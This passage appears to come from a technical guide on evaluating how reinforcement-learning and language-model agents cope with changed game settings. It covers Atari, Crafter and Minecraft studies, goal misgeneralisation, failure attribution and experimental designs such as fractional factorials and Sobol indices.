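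Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN agents for 50 million frames in the default mode of four games, then tested them in other modes, averaging 100 episodes from each of five training runs. They also trained agents from scratch in each of the other modes. The results for Freeway were:

| Freeway mode | Trained in the default mode | Trained in this mode | Best single action, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
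| Default | 31.4 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| More and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| The same traffic, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

With cars that speed up and slow down, the trained agents scored about half as much as the specialists, so the drop is largely due to brittleness. In the busier modes, the comparison with specialists is almost useless as a measure of robustness. The specialist gap of −0.1 in the last row doesn't show that the trained agents are robust, because both sets of agents missed easy points. An agent that repeats a single action, which in Freeway means always moving up, scores 4.2 without any training.

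The agents became more specialised as they trained. Farebrother and colleagues tested versions saved at different stages of training on the default mode, and scores in the two busy modes rose at first and then fell. The last saved version was the best at the original game but not at its variations.

Training with dropout and weight penalties, two standard ways to keep a network from memorising its training data, raised the score in busy traffic from 0.2 to 5.8. The benefit was larger with further training. After another 50 million frames in busy traffic, these agents scored 25.4, while agents trained only in busy traffic scored 7.5 after 100 million frames. The agents had learned something useful in the default mode but needed more practice to use it.

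Most of the modes that Farebrother and colleagues tested were harder than the default or hid part of the screen, so a drop in performance could have come from the added difficulty or from the agent's brittleness. They needed agents trained in each mode to tell the two apart. HackAtari's simplifications made the case for brittleness stronger, because added difficulty couldn't explain a drop on an easier game.

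Even smaller changes can matter. In *Physical Atari* (2026), robots learned to play Atari games in real time. After six hours of learning on each of six games, the agents did measurably better on the robot body they had learned with than on another that differed only slightly. In Pong, a tiny timing mismatch was enough to ruin performance. Further learning on the new body improved the scores, as further practice had in Freeway.

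Researchers still use HackAtari. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 original Atari games, with five training runs for each algorithm, and tested them on HackAtari's variations. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast remake of the Atari games, lets researchers edit the games directly.

### After the monsters are gone

Removing a threat can reveal a habit that would look sensible under a stronger threat. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with a game on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no points, so a good player collects them while there are monsters about and goes for apples once the monsters are gone.

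Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested them on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, and from then on shields are useless. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields anyway, and over the whole episode they picked up more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

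The rules "prefer shields to apples" and "prefer shields to apples while there are monsters" would have worked about equally well in the short episodes. The agents' behavior fell somewhere between the two, since they ate some apples after the monsters had gone, but fewer than they could have.

| Monsters on the grid | Always prefer shields | Prefer shields only while there are monsters |
|---|---|---|
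| 10 | Goes for shields | Goes for shields |
| 5 | Goes for shields | Goes for shields |
| 1 | Goes for shields | Goes for shields |
| 0 | Goes for shields | Goes for apples |

A sweep from five monsters upwards would not distinguish these rules, because the two players differ only in the last row. With ten monsters, for example, both rush for shields, and both may score well for that setting.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that got stuck in a corner when the monsters disappeared would instead have lost its skills. The two failures can lower the score by the same amount, so a tester also has to look at what the agent does. Here, the number of shields it collects after the last monster dies helps distinguish them.

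The score alone might not have revealed the problem. An agent that wastes half its time on shields may still collect apples faster once monsters are no longer chasing it, so its score rises in the safer part of the game. Only the comparison with the agents trained on longer episodes shows that it should have risen more.

Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps, because they had experienced the game without monsters. After the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. However, the test episodes were eight times as long as the short training episodes, so agents trained on the short ones faced longer episodes as well as missing monsters. Testing those agents on 25-step episodes that start without monsters would show whether the absence of monsters is enough to cause the behaviour.

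A tester can try something similar in Crafter by setting zombie spawns to zero and recording how much time the agent spends on defence, such as walling itself in with stone. The result is harder to interpret than in the grid game, where the agent sees the whole board and no new monsters arrive. A Crafter agent sees only its surroundings and can't rule out a zombie coming out of the dark, so some caution at night remains reasonable. Crafter agents also have plenty of quiet moments in training, particularly by day, which should make them less likely to treat every moment as dangerous.

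Setting damage to zero instead would test whether the agent can learn that zombies are harmless. Zombies would still appear and chase the player, and the agent could still earn the achievement for defeating one, but their blows would do no damage. Running from the first zombie would be sensible given the evidence the agent had, but an agent that still ran after fifty harmless blows would be failing to adapt.

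### Untrained agents and experienced people

The comparison between agents and people in these studies looks unfair. The agents practised one game and then played another with frozen weights, while people brought a lifetime of experience with balls, traffic and falling objects. People know that it is safe to walk past a row of parked cars, but an agent that has only seen moving cars has had no chance to learn this. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Human-level but not human-like*, found that deep reinforcement learning agents don't use visual information the way people do. People can also learn during the test, so if they play the easier version second, they have had more practice by then.

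This is a good objection to the claim in the title of the 2025 paper by Delfosse and colleagues, that such agents are nowhere near human intelligence. A contest between people and agents with such different experience can't settle how intelligent either is. But the argument from simplification uses people only to check that the new version is no harder, and that can be shown just as well without them. In Pong, the evidence includes the rules and the agents that trained against the lazy opponent and won by 18.1 points.

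Lack of training explains the drop. In training, the opponent's paddle had always moved with the ball, so the agents came to rely on it. But the test still shows that they mostly can't return the ball when the opponent stands still.

Agents also don't always need human experience to do better. The Pong agents that saw the objects on a black background had practised the same game as the others, and the information they needed was already on the original screen. Their score fell by only one point against the lazy opponent.

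The objection is stronger when the agent had nothing to learn from in training. The Kangaroo agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level, so their score of 0 is better described as a missing skill than as reliance on the wrong clue. Before calling a failure a shortcut, a tester should ask whether an agent with the same training could have learned the right behaviour. An agent could have done so in Pong, but it is doubtful that one could have in Kangaroo.

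A high score in the original game doesn't prove that an agent has the skill the game seems to require, because the score may depend on a regularity that even an easier version removes. The agent may still do well at harder settings that keep this regularity, so a difficulty sweep that only makes the game harder can miss the problem.

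## Finding out why the score changed

Researchers could explain the failure in Pong because they already suspected the opponent's paddle, but in most sweeps the tester starts without a likely cause in mind. Suppose a Crafter agent scores 14 with the usual number of zombies and 11 with twice as many. It may be losing fights, sleeping in exposed places, or going hungry because it spends its time running away. To find out, the tester can break the score into achievements, record how episodes end, compare what the agent did before things went wrong, and replay chosen moments with one thing changed.

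### Splitting the score by achievement

Crafter pays one point per achievement, so the drop in return splits exactly. If pᵢ(m) is the share of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i at multiplier m, then

J(π, 1) − J(π, m) = Σ [pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(m)] + H

Here H is the difference in health reward, which is at most 0.9 in either direction. In Craftax, each term also has to be multiplied by the achievement's points. Here are five achievements from an invented sweep of zombie spawns:

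| Achievement | Success at multiplier 1 | At 2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a cow | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Defeat a zombie | 85% | 95% | −0.10 |
| Wake up after sleep | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Collect a diamond | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |

The agent collects half as many diamonds at multiplier 2 because it gets the iron pickaxe it needs to mine them in fewer episodes. Once it has the pickaxe, it collects a diamond in two thirds of episodes at both settings. The success rate for waking up falls the most, so the next thing to check is what happens to the agent at night.

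A step can get harder without its ratio changing, because the episodes that still reach the pickaxe at multiplier 2 probably took place in the easier worlds.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on a similar chain in Minecraft. Three mid-sized models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs, but reached a diamond in only 32% to 40% and obsidian in at most 4%. The sharp fall after the pickaxe shows where progress stopped but not why, since an agent can miss a diamond by searching badly, dying or running out of time.

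### How the episode ended

A log of deaths is more useful if it records the character's state as well as what killed it. NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to test agents, records both. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, published in 2022, reports that for the top rule-based entry, starvation was the cause of death in 5% of the records, but the character had fainted from lack of food in 32%. Counting only the causes of death would have badly underestimated the effect of hunger.

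In Crafter, the equivalent is to record the source of the last damage along with the player's food, water, energy and recent injuries. The player heals only while it has some food, water and energy, so a zombie can kill an agent whose main mistake was not eating.

Shares of deaths can also mislead, because an agent dies only once per episode. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports that starvation became a less prominent cause of death as agents trained. The likely reason was that they had started to go deeper and fight monsters, and so died in combat before they could starve. Dividing deaths by the time survived corrects for some of this, as in this invented case with 100 episodes per setting:

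| Spawn multiplier | Total steps survived | Starved | Killed by zombies | Starved per 10,000 steps | Killed by zombies per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 40 | 60 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 25 | 75 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Starvation falls from 40% of deaths to 25%, but the agent starves slightly more often per step alive. Even the per-step rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the agent never starves in the first few hundred steps, and those steps make up most of a short episode. Comparing the same stretch of the episode at both settings is safer.

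### Behaviour before the first failure

An agent should behave differently after a zombie hurts it, since hiding is sensible with two health points left. Comparing whole episodes therefore doesn't separate the agent's mistake from its reaction to being hurt. The tester can avoid this by using the same worlds at each multiplier and comparing behaviour only up to a fixed event, such as the first blow from a zombie. Comparisons late in the episode are also biased, because the agents still alive at step 1,000 with doubled zombies are those that were lucky or careful.

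What to measure depends on the suspicion:

| Suspicion | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agent starts fights when too weak | Its health when each fight begins |
| It neglects food | Its food level each time it eats |
| It sleeps in the open | The share of sleeping steps with an open square beside it |
| It is too timid | The share of daytime steps it spends moving away from zombies |

*CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for Crafter, supports the third measure. Its guide to the game recommends building a shelter at night and notes that stone, once placed, blocks enemies.

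Plotting cumulative reward against time can also help explain a change in score. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) does this for Crafter agents, ending each curve when the agent dies. If the curve at doubled spawn rates follows the ordinary one but ends earlier, the agent is collecting points as fast as before but dying sooner. If the curve is lower from the start, zombies are slowing the agent down even while it survives.

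None of these records can prove a cause. An agent might be hungry in most episodes where zombies kill it, but perhaps because it kept running from zombies. Testers commonly have a person or a language model read a finished episode and name the failure, but a reader can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make this objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that the tester should instead return to a saved moment, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue.

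### Restarting the agent from chosen states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did something similar with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, avoiding five enemies and earning reward the first time it covers each segment. Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game so they could edit its state before play began, then tested a fully trained DQN agent that did well from the usual start.

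In one test they marked a single segment as already covered. The agent was now slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. They went on to make five kinds of change, one at a time, and trained a benchmark agent on each:

| Change before play began | Benchmark agent's reward, compared with the original agent's normal reward |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
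| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |

The original agent did worst with filled segments and with new starting positions. In both cases it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. The benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% under those conditions, so the states themselves did not cause the low scores. The benchmark agent for removing enemies earned 14%, but fewer enemies can hardly make the game that much harder, so that agent must have learned badly and its score doesn't measure the difficulty of the change.

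The single changes are useful because they isolate a cause. Witty and colleagues also put the agent into unfamiliar but reachable positions, by making it take 10 or 20 random actions or by handing it a game that a person or another agent had started. These positions differ from the usual ones in where the player is, where the enemies are and which segments are filled, so if the agent fails, the tester doesn't know which difference was responsible.

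They also compared the reward that the agent's network predicted from each state with the reward the agent then earned. At the normal start, the errors were small and fell on both sides of zero. In the altered states, the network always predicted too much. Overestimates are harder to interpret in a difficulty sweep, because a network trained at normal damage will predict too much reward at doubled damage even if it recognises every situation perfectly.

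Restarting from a saved game can show whether an agent is struggling because of the multiplier's current value or because of what happened earlier in the run. For example, the tester could save the game at step 300 of a run with doubled spawns and continue it many times, half with spawns still doubled and half with spawns back to normal. If the agent does well once spawns return to normal, it was still in good shape at step 300. If it does badly either way, it was probably already in trouble, and the tester can go back to an earlier step or refill the agent's food and try again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a related method for language-model agents. It samples a new action at one step of a failed run, continues from there, and measures how much the results change.

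A restart can also isolate a single skill. Yi and colleagues divided progress in Minecraft into eleven stages and started an agent at each one with everything it needed from earlier stages. They ran every stage under two conditions. In one, the agent's tools could use only what the agent had seen, and in the other they could look up hidden objects nearby.

| Stages | Completed with ordinary knowledge | Completed with hidden objects revealed |
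|---|---|---|
| Five crafting and building stages with nothing hidden to find | 148 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
| Five stages that require a search | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 |
| One stage of fighting in a fortress, with weapons supplied | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The agent almost never failed at crafting or building. In the search stages, it failed mostly because it couldn't find what it needed, but in the fortress it usually died even when its tools revealed the targets. These results come from one model in one world, although a second model showed the same pattern in the search stages.

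Time limits can distort such tests. With ordinary knowledge, the same model completed the iron stage in only 15 of 30 isolated runs, but it made an iron pickaxe in 92% of its full games, where it had more time and could respawn.

The tester should also check that a saved game continues as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Copies of the same state always matched each other, so the problem showed up only when they were compared with the original run. They diverged from it in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number stream, and adding it removed every mismatch.

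### Two agents with the same drop

In an invented example of the whole procedure, agents F and G play Crafter. Both score 14 at the ordinary zombie spawn rate and 10 when the rate is doubled. These scores exclude the two achievements for eating. At the doubled rate, zombies strike the final blow in 85% of each agent's deaths. From these results, one would probably conclude that both agents need more practice at fighting.

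| Measurement | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|
| Return at ordinary spawns | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Return at doubled spawns | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Median food level at death, doubled spawns | 6 | 0 |
| Return at ordinary spawns, food kept full | 14.2 | 14.6 |
| Return at doubled spawns, food kept full | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Fights won from full health and food | 55% | 90% |

The first hint is that Agent G often lets its food run out before it looks for a cow, and it can't heal while its food is at zero. With few zombies it usually eats in time to recover before the next fight, but with twice as many it often doesn't.

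The zombies could still have caused the low food at death, so the tester runs both settings again and refills the agent's food at every step. Agent F still loses 3.9 points when spawns double, but agent G now loses only 1.2. Neglected food therefore accounts for most of G's drop and almost none of F's. The last row confirms that F's weakness is fighting, since F loses the same fight almost half the time even when it starts with full health and food.

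A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Setting zombie damage to zero would have been a poor test because it would help both agents. F would survive the fights it fought badly, and G would no longer need to heal after fights.

### Changing the number of objects

Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, ran an early test of this kind in Crafter, called CrafterOODnum. They trained agents in worlds with one set of object numbers and tested them in worlds with another:

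| World | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (×4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Easy (×2) | 380 | 102 | 46 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Default | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Hard (×2) | 95 | 27 | 13 | 33 | 19 |
| Hard (×4) | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |
| Mix (×4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 60 | 38 |

All 22 achievements remain possible in every world. The six agents learned with PPO for a million steps, with ten training runs each. Two used ordinary image networks, two added memory, and two were "object-centric", meaning they used attention to pick out the relevant parts of the image. The table gives Crafter's official score, out of 100, for one agent of each type, first in the training world and then the test world.

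| Training world → test world | Ordinary PPO | PPO with memory | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (×2) → Default | 12.4 → 10.4 | 13.3 → 11.4 | 15.0 → 13.0 |
| Easy (×4) → Default | 13.1 → 8.8 | 15.0 → 9.8 | 18.6 → 12.8 |
| Mix (×4) → Default | 13.4 → 9.2 | 14.7 → 10.5 | 15.5 → 10.6 |
| Default → Mix (×4) | 10.2 → 11.2 | 12.1 → 12.2 | 11.3 → 12.6 |
| Default → Easy (×2) | 10.3 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 12.9 | 11.1 → 11.4 |
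| Default → Easy (×4) | 10.3 → 11.3 | 11.8 → 11.9 | 11.5 → 12.9 |
| Easy (×2) → Hard (×2) | 11.7 → 8.0 | 13.4 → 9.2 | 15.4 → 10.5 |
| Easy (×4) → Hard (×4) | 14.6 → 3.0 | 15.3 → 3.4 | 17.8 → 4.9 |

Some rows contain the specialist scores needed to interpret others. The object-centric agent fell from 18.6 to 12.8 when it moved from Easy (×4) to Default, but agents of the same type trained in Default scored only about 11.3 there. The drop therefore came from the harder world, and the easy training had helped. Ordinary PPO scored 8.8 after the same move, below its specialist's 10.3. When ordinary PPO moved from Default to Easy (×4), its score rose from 10.3 to 11.3, but agents trained there scored 13.1 and 14.6 in two comparisons.

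The collapse in Hard (×4) is harder to explain, because that world has both fewer resources and more enemies. Comparing Easy (×4) with Mix (×4) helps, because they have the same numbers of trees, coal and cows, but Mix has 60 zombies instead of 3. Across all six types, agents trained in Default averaged 11.9 in Easy (×4) and 11.7 in Mix (×4). Extra enemies hardly mattered when resources were plentiful, so scarcity is a plausible cause of much of the collapse.

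It isn't proof, because the agents that collapsed had trained with only three zombies, and enemies may do more harm when food is scarce. Testing them in one world with Hard resources and Easy enemies, and in another with Easy resources and Hard enemies, would give a clearer answer. They were also weak players, since ordinary PPO reached 29.1 in the default game when trained for 20 million steps instead of one million.

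Stanić and colleagues also tested changes in the objects' colours, and scores fell most when agents had never seen the new colours in training.

### Learning with different numbers of zombies

The zombie experiment by Huang and colleagues used language models that act through text and short programs. It compared four ways of playing Crafter:

- **ReAct** reasons and acts in turn, and carries nothing over from one episode to the next.
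- **OPO** (online prompt optimisation) has a language model read recent episodes and update the written instructions that the player receives.
- **Voyager** sets itself goals and adds new programs to a skill library, but never edits the old ones.
- **SpeedRunner** has a coding agent analyse records of past episodes and add, edit or delete programs in a small library.

Each of the three learning methods trained for 200 episodes at each of three zombie frequencies: zero, ordinary and double. The runs at zero and double differed from the ordinary runs only in that setting. Because each method was retrained at every frequency, the experiment measures how well it learns at that frequency, not whether skills learned with few zombies still work with many.

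SpeedRunner was the only method that beat ReAct at all three frequencies. OPO's written advice helped when zombies were few, but its performance collapsed once they were frequent enough. Voyager followed a similar pattern, and at the ordinary and doubled frequencies it did worse with its library than without one. Scores were low at every frequency. At the ordinary one, every method unlocked less than 30% of the achievements on average, and Voyager came last with 14.7%.

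To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured the share of learned functions that mentioned a creature or combat. The last column below is that share multiplied by the size of the library.

| Method | Zombie frequency | Functions in library | Share mentioning combat | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 0 | 1,368 | 0.7% | 10 |
| Voyager | 1 | 1,077 | 2.9% | 31 |
| Voyager | 2 | 590 | 11.5% | 68 |
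| SpeedRunner | 0 | 25 | 24.0% | 6 |
| SpeedRunner | 1 | 22 | 31.5% | 7 |
| SpeedRunner | 2 | 32 | 53.1% | 17 |

SpeedRunner has the higher share in every case. But at doubled frequency, Voyager has about four times as many combat functions and still does worse, so the amount of combat code can't explain the scores by itself.

How the libraries changed may explain more. At doubled frequency, SpeedRunner had about 17 combat functions, and 11 of them were existing routines for gathering and moving that it had edited to add an option for fighting. Any program that called one of these routines could then use the same defence. Voyager couldn't edit existing functions, so it wrote a new one for each encounter, such as one for collecting a log while avoiding a zombie in front and another for when the zombie was to the east.

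Huang and colleagues tested one rival explanation directly, namely that Voyager's library had grown too long for the language model to use. They took the 909 skills from one run at the ordinary frequency and showed the player only the most recent ones:

| Skills visible | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of achievements unlocked | 17.3% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 17.4% | 12.7% | 15.3% |

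The three shortest libraries did worse than the full one, and none clearly beat having no skills at all. If length were the main problem, a short library should have done better. With only one run and 30 test worlds, the differences between columns may be noise, but there is no sign that trimming the library fixes the problem.

No comparable test shows that SpeedRunner's combat options caused its success. Replaying the same worlds with those options switched off would test this. The result may also depend on the language model, since the zombie experiment used only GPT-5.4-mini. With Gemini-3-Flash at the ordinary frequency, SpeedRunner scored significantly lower than OPO, and Huang and colleagues suspect that leaving so many decisions to fixed programs made the player too rigid.

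A tester could also use the saved libraries for a zero-shot sweep. They could freeze the library that SpeedRunner learned without zombies, run it at doubled zombie frequency, and compare it with the library learned at that frequency. If the frozen library did much worse, the tester could add the fighting option to its gathering routines and see how much of the gap closed.

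## Changing several settings together

An agent may cope with tougher zombies, stronger blows or more frequent attacks separately but die when all three are combined. A one-at-a-time sweep can't reveal this, because it changes one multiplier and keeps the others at 1. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so the tester has to choose which ones to try.

### One fight, three multipliers

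An ordinary zombie in Craftax has 5 health points and takes 2 from the player with each blow. Assume that the player's sword also removes 2 points per hit. The player then needs three hits to kill the zombie, or five if its health doubles to 10. If the zombie lands blows at a steady rate for as long as the fight lasts, the longer fight costs the player 5/3 as much health. Doubling damage doubles the cost of each blow, so the two changes together multiply the health lost per fight by

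5/3 × 2 ≈ 3.3

If the player also meets twice as many zombies, it loses health about 6.7 times as fast as in the original game. Adding the three increases (67%, 100% and 100%) would give only 3.7 times.

These figures assume that the player and mobs trade blows at a constant rate, with no healing and no cap on the number of mobs. All three assumptions can fail in the real game. Because of the zombie's cooldown, a player that hits it on every step may take only one blow, whether the zombie has normal or doubled health. Doubling health and damage together would then double the loss instead of multiplying it by 3.3. The cap matters most on the first underground floor, where doubling the spawn chance adds few fights. Tougher zombies also live longer, which leaves less room under the cap for new ones.

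Healing explains how an agent can pass every single test and fail the combination. A player with food, water and energy regains a point every 26 steps, or about 3.8 points per 100 steps. Suppose an agent loses 0.9 points per 100 steps to zombies in the original game, and the other two assumptions hold:

| What the tester doubles | Health lost per 100 steps | Does healing keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | Yes |
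| Mob health | 1.5 | Yes |
| Mob damage | 1.8 | Yes |
| Encounters | 1.8 | Yes |
| Health and damage | 3.0 | Yes |
| Health and encounters | 3.0 | Yes |
| Damage and encounters | 3.6 | Yes |
| All three | 6.0 | No |

With all three settings doubled, the agent loses 2.2 more health points than it heals every 100 steps, so nine points last a little over 400 steps. Testing every pair would not have revealed the problem either. A real agent would probably get into trouble sooner, because fights come in clusters and a loss of 3.6 points leaves almost no reserve.

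### Measuring an interaction

An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects don't add up to. For two multipliers, the tester needs the average return at four settings:

interaction = J(2, 2) − J(2, 1) − J(1, 2) + J(1, 1)

Suppose a Crafter agent scores 20 in the original game, 18 with enemy health doubled and 17 with damage doubled. The separate losses are two and three points, so if the losses add, the agent should score 15 with both changes. If it scores 9, the interaction is 9 − 15 = −6.

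An interaction takes more episodes to measure than a drop because it combines four averages instead of two. If each average has a standard error of 0.5 and the errors are independent, a drop's standard error is 0.7 and an interaction's is 1.0. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the drop therefore takes twice as many episodes at each setting. Playing the same worlds at all four settings can reduce both standard errors.

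The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In the fight above, the combined ratio is exactly the product of the separate ratios, so there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale. But the tester should measure the interaction in health points, because the player dies when it runs out of them.

Scores near the minimum can make an agent look more resilient than it is. If the same agent scored 6 at doubled health, 5 at doubled damage and 3 with both, the interaction would be +12. It would be positive because either change alone took away most of the agent's points and left few to lose, not because one change protected the agent from the other.

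Some settings offset each other. Doubling the number of kills needed to open a ladder delays the player less if monsters also arrive twice as fast, and faster hunger does less harm if there are more cows.

### What one-at-a-time sweeps leave out

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) used geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. They were writing about mathematical models in general, where this was the most popular way to find out which inputs matter.

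Their argument applies to MiniCraftax and its 12 settings. Each setting can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the original game at 0. For a multiplier between 0.25 and 4, the rescaled value is half its base-2 logarithm. The possible combinations then form a 12-dimensional cube with the original game at its centre. A one-at-a-time sweep moves from the centre along one axis at a time, so every point it tests lies within the ball of radius 1 that just touches the cube's faces.

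In two dimensions the ball is a circle inside a square, and it covers 79% of the area. The share shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. For an even number of settings k, it is

(π/4)^(k/2) / (k/2)!

This gives 31% for four settings, 0.25% for ten and 0.03% for twelve. Saltelli (2016) describes the ten-input case as leaving 99.75% of possible combinations unexplored. With twelve settings, the cube has 4,096 corners, where every setting is at an extreme, and each corner is about 3.5 times as far from the centre as the furthest point in the sweep.

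The ball overstates the sweep's coverage, because the sweep tests only points on 12 lines, which have no volume. The untested volume is a problem only if agents score differently there than the sweep would predict. If the effects of all 12 settings added up, the 12 separate curves would predict the score at every corner, but neither the geometry nor the sweep can show whether the effects add up. A one-at-a-time sweep is still the easiest way to connect a change in score to a cause, so it makes sense to run one first and then add combinations.

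A one-at-a-time sweep also needs few runs, where a run means testing the agent at one combination of settings. With 12 settings and five values per setting, including the original, it needs 12 × 4 + 1 = 49 runs. The full grid needs 5¹², or about 244 million, which would take almost eight years even at one second per run.

### Designs that need fewer runs

The easiest way to reduce the number of combinations is to drop settings that can't affect the agent, such as the health loss multiplier for an agent that never starves. A setting should be dropped only if it still can't affect the agent when the other settings change. For example, doubling the number of zombies may keep the agent from eating, and the health loss multiplier would then affect it.

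**Pairwise grids.** Twelve settings form 66 pairs. A tester who compares only the original value of each setting with one harder value needs 66 runs for the pairs, 12 for the single changes and one for the original game, or 79 in total. With five values per setting, each pair has 16 combinations that change both settings, and the total rises to 1,105. Two values for all pairs, plus a full five-by-five grid for the few that interact strongly, are often enough.

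**Two-level fractional factorials.** A factorial design tests every combination of a low and a high value, which takes eight runs for three settings and 4,096 for twelve. A fractional factorial runs a carefully chosen part of them. Here is half of the eight-run design for the fight, with encounters doubled only when health and damage are both at 1 or both at 2:

| Run | Mob health | Mob damage | Encounters | Health lost per 100 steps |
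|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 |

Each setting is at 2 in two runs and at 1 in the other two. To estimate the effect of encounters, the tester subtracts the average of runs 2 and 3 from the average of runs 1 and 4, which gives 3.9 − 1.65 = 2.25. Using all eight runs would have given an estimate of 1.8. The extra 0.45 comes from the interaction between health and damage. This design can't separate that interaction from the effect of encounters, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

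Running a larger fraction of the combinations reduces aliasing. For 12 settings, a standard 32-run design separates the effect of each setting from all pairwise interactions but mixes some of those interactions with one another. Separating all the pairs takes 256 runs in the usual designs. Both designs assume that interactions among three or more settings are small, which is not true of the fight. Testing each setting at only two levels also doesn't reveal where between them the score drops, so a threshold in a single multiplier would be missed.

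**Latin hypercube sampling.** This method spreads a chosen number of runs over the whole range of every setting:

1. Divide each setting's range into as many equal slices as there will be runs, on a log scale for multipliers.
2. Draw one random value from each slice.
3. Shuffle the values of each setting separately.
4. Combine the first value of every setting into the first run, the second values into the second run, and so on.

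With two settings between 0.25 and 4 and only four runs, the result might be:

| Run | Mob damage | Mob health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.80 |

Each setting has one value in each of the four slices, which ordinary random sampling would rarely achieve. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, compared random and Latin hypercube sampling on a series of test problems, repeating each sample several times. The Latin hypercube samples tended to give more stable results.

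The method spreads each setting's values across its range but doesn't guarantee any particular combination. None of the four runs above has both damage and health over 2. Each multiplier has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 2 over this range, so damage, health and spawns all exceed 2 in about one run in 64, or about three runs in a sample of 200. A tester who suspects that this combination causes problems should add it by hand.

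A simpler extension repeats the one-at-a-time sweep from several random starting points instead of only from the original game. With 12 settings, each starting point takes 13 runs, one unchanged and one for each setting, so ten starting points take 130. If doubling damage lowers the agent's score by two points from one start and nine from another, its effect depends on the other settings or on its own starting value.

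### Sobol indices

After sampling many combinations, the tester can ask how much of the variation in the score comes from each setting. Sobol indices answer this with two numbers per setting. Let Y be the agent's average return and X₁, X₂ and so on the settings, drawn independently from their ranges. The first-order index of setting i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To picture the numerator, fix Xᵢ at one value, average the return over all the other settings, and then see how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The index is the share of the variance that the setting explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction that the setting takes part in:

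Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all settings except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

For Tᵢ, the tester fixes every setting except Xᵢ, measures how much the return varies with Xᵢ, and averages that variation over the values of the other settings. If Tᵢ is much larger than Sᵢ, Xᵢ affects the return mainly through its interactions with other settings.

An extreme case is Y = X₁ · X₂, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so Var(Y) = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

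- For any fixed X₁, the average of Y is X₁ × 0 = 0. This average never varies, so S₁ = 0.
- For any fixed X₂, the variance of Y is X₂²/3. Its average is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, the whole variance, so T₁ = 1.

The same holds for X₂. Together the two inputs completely determine Y, although neither has any effect on average. A one-at-a-time sweep from the centre would vary one input while holding the other at 0, so Y would be 0 throughout and both curves would be flat.

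Difficulty multipliers rarely cancel out like this. If the harm from zombies is the spawn multiplier times the damage multiplier, and both are uniform between 0 and 2, then each first-order index is 3/7 and each total index is 4/7. Interaction now accounts for only a seventh of the variance, although the formula is still a product of two inputs. Sobol indices therefore depend on the agent, the game and the chosen ranges, so they mean little unless the tester publishes the ranges.

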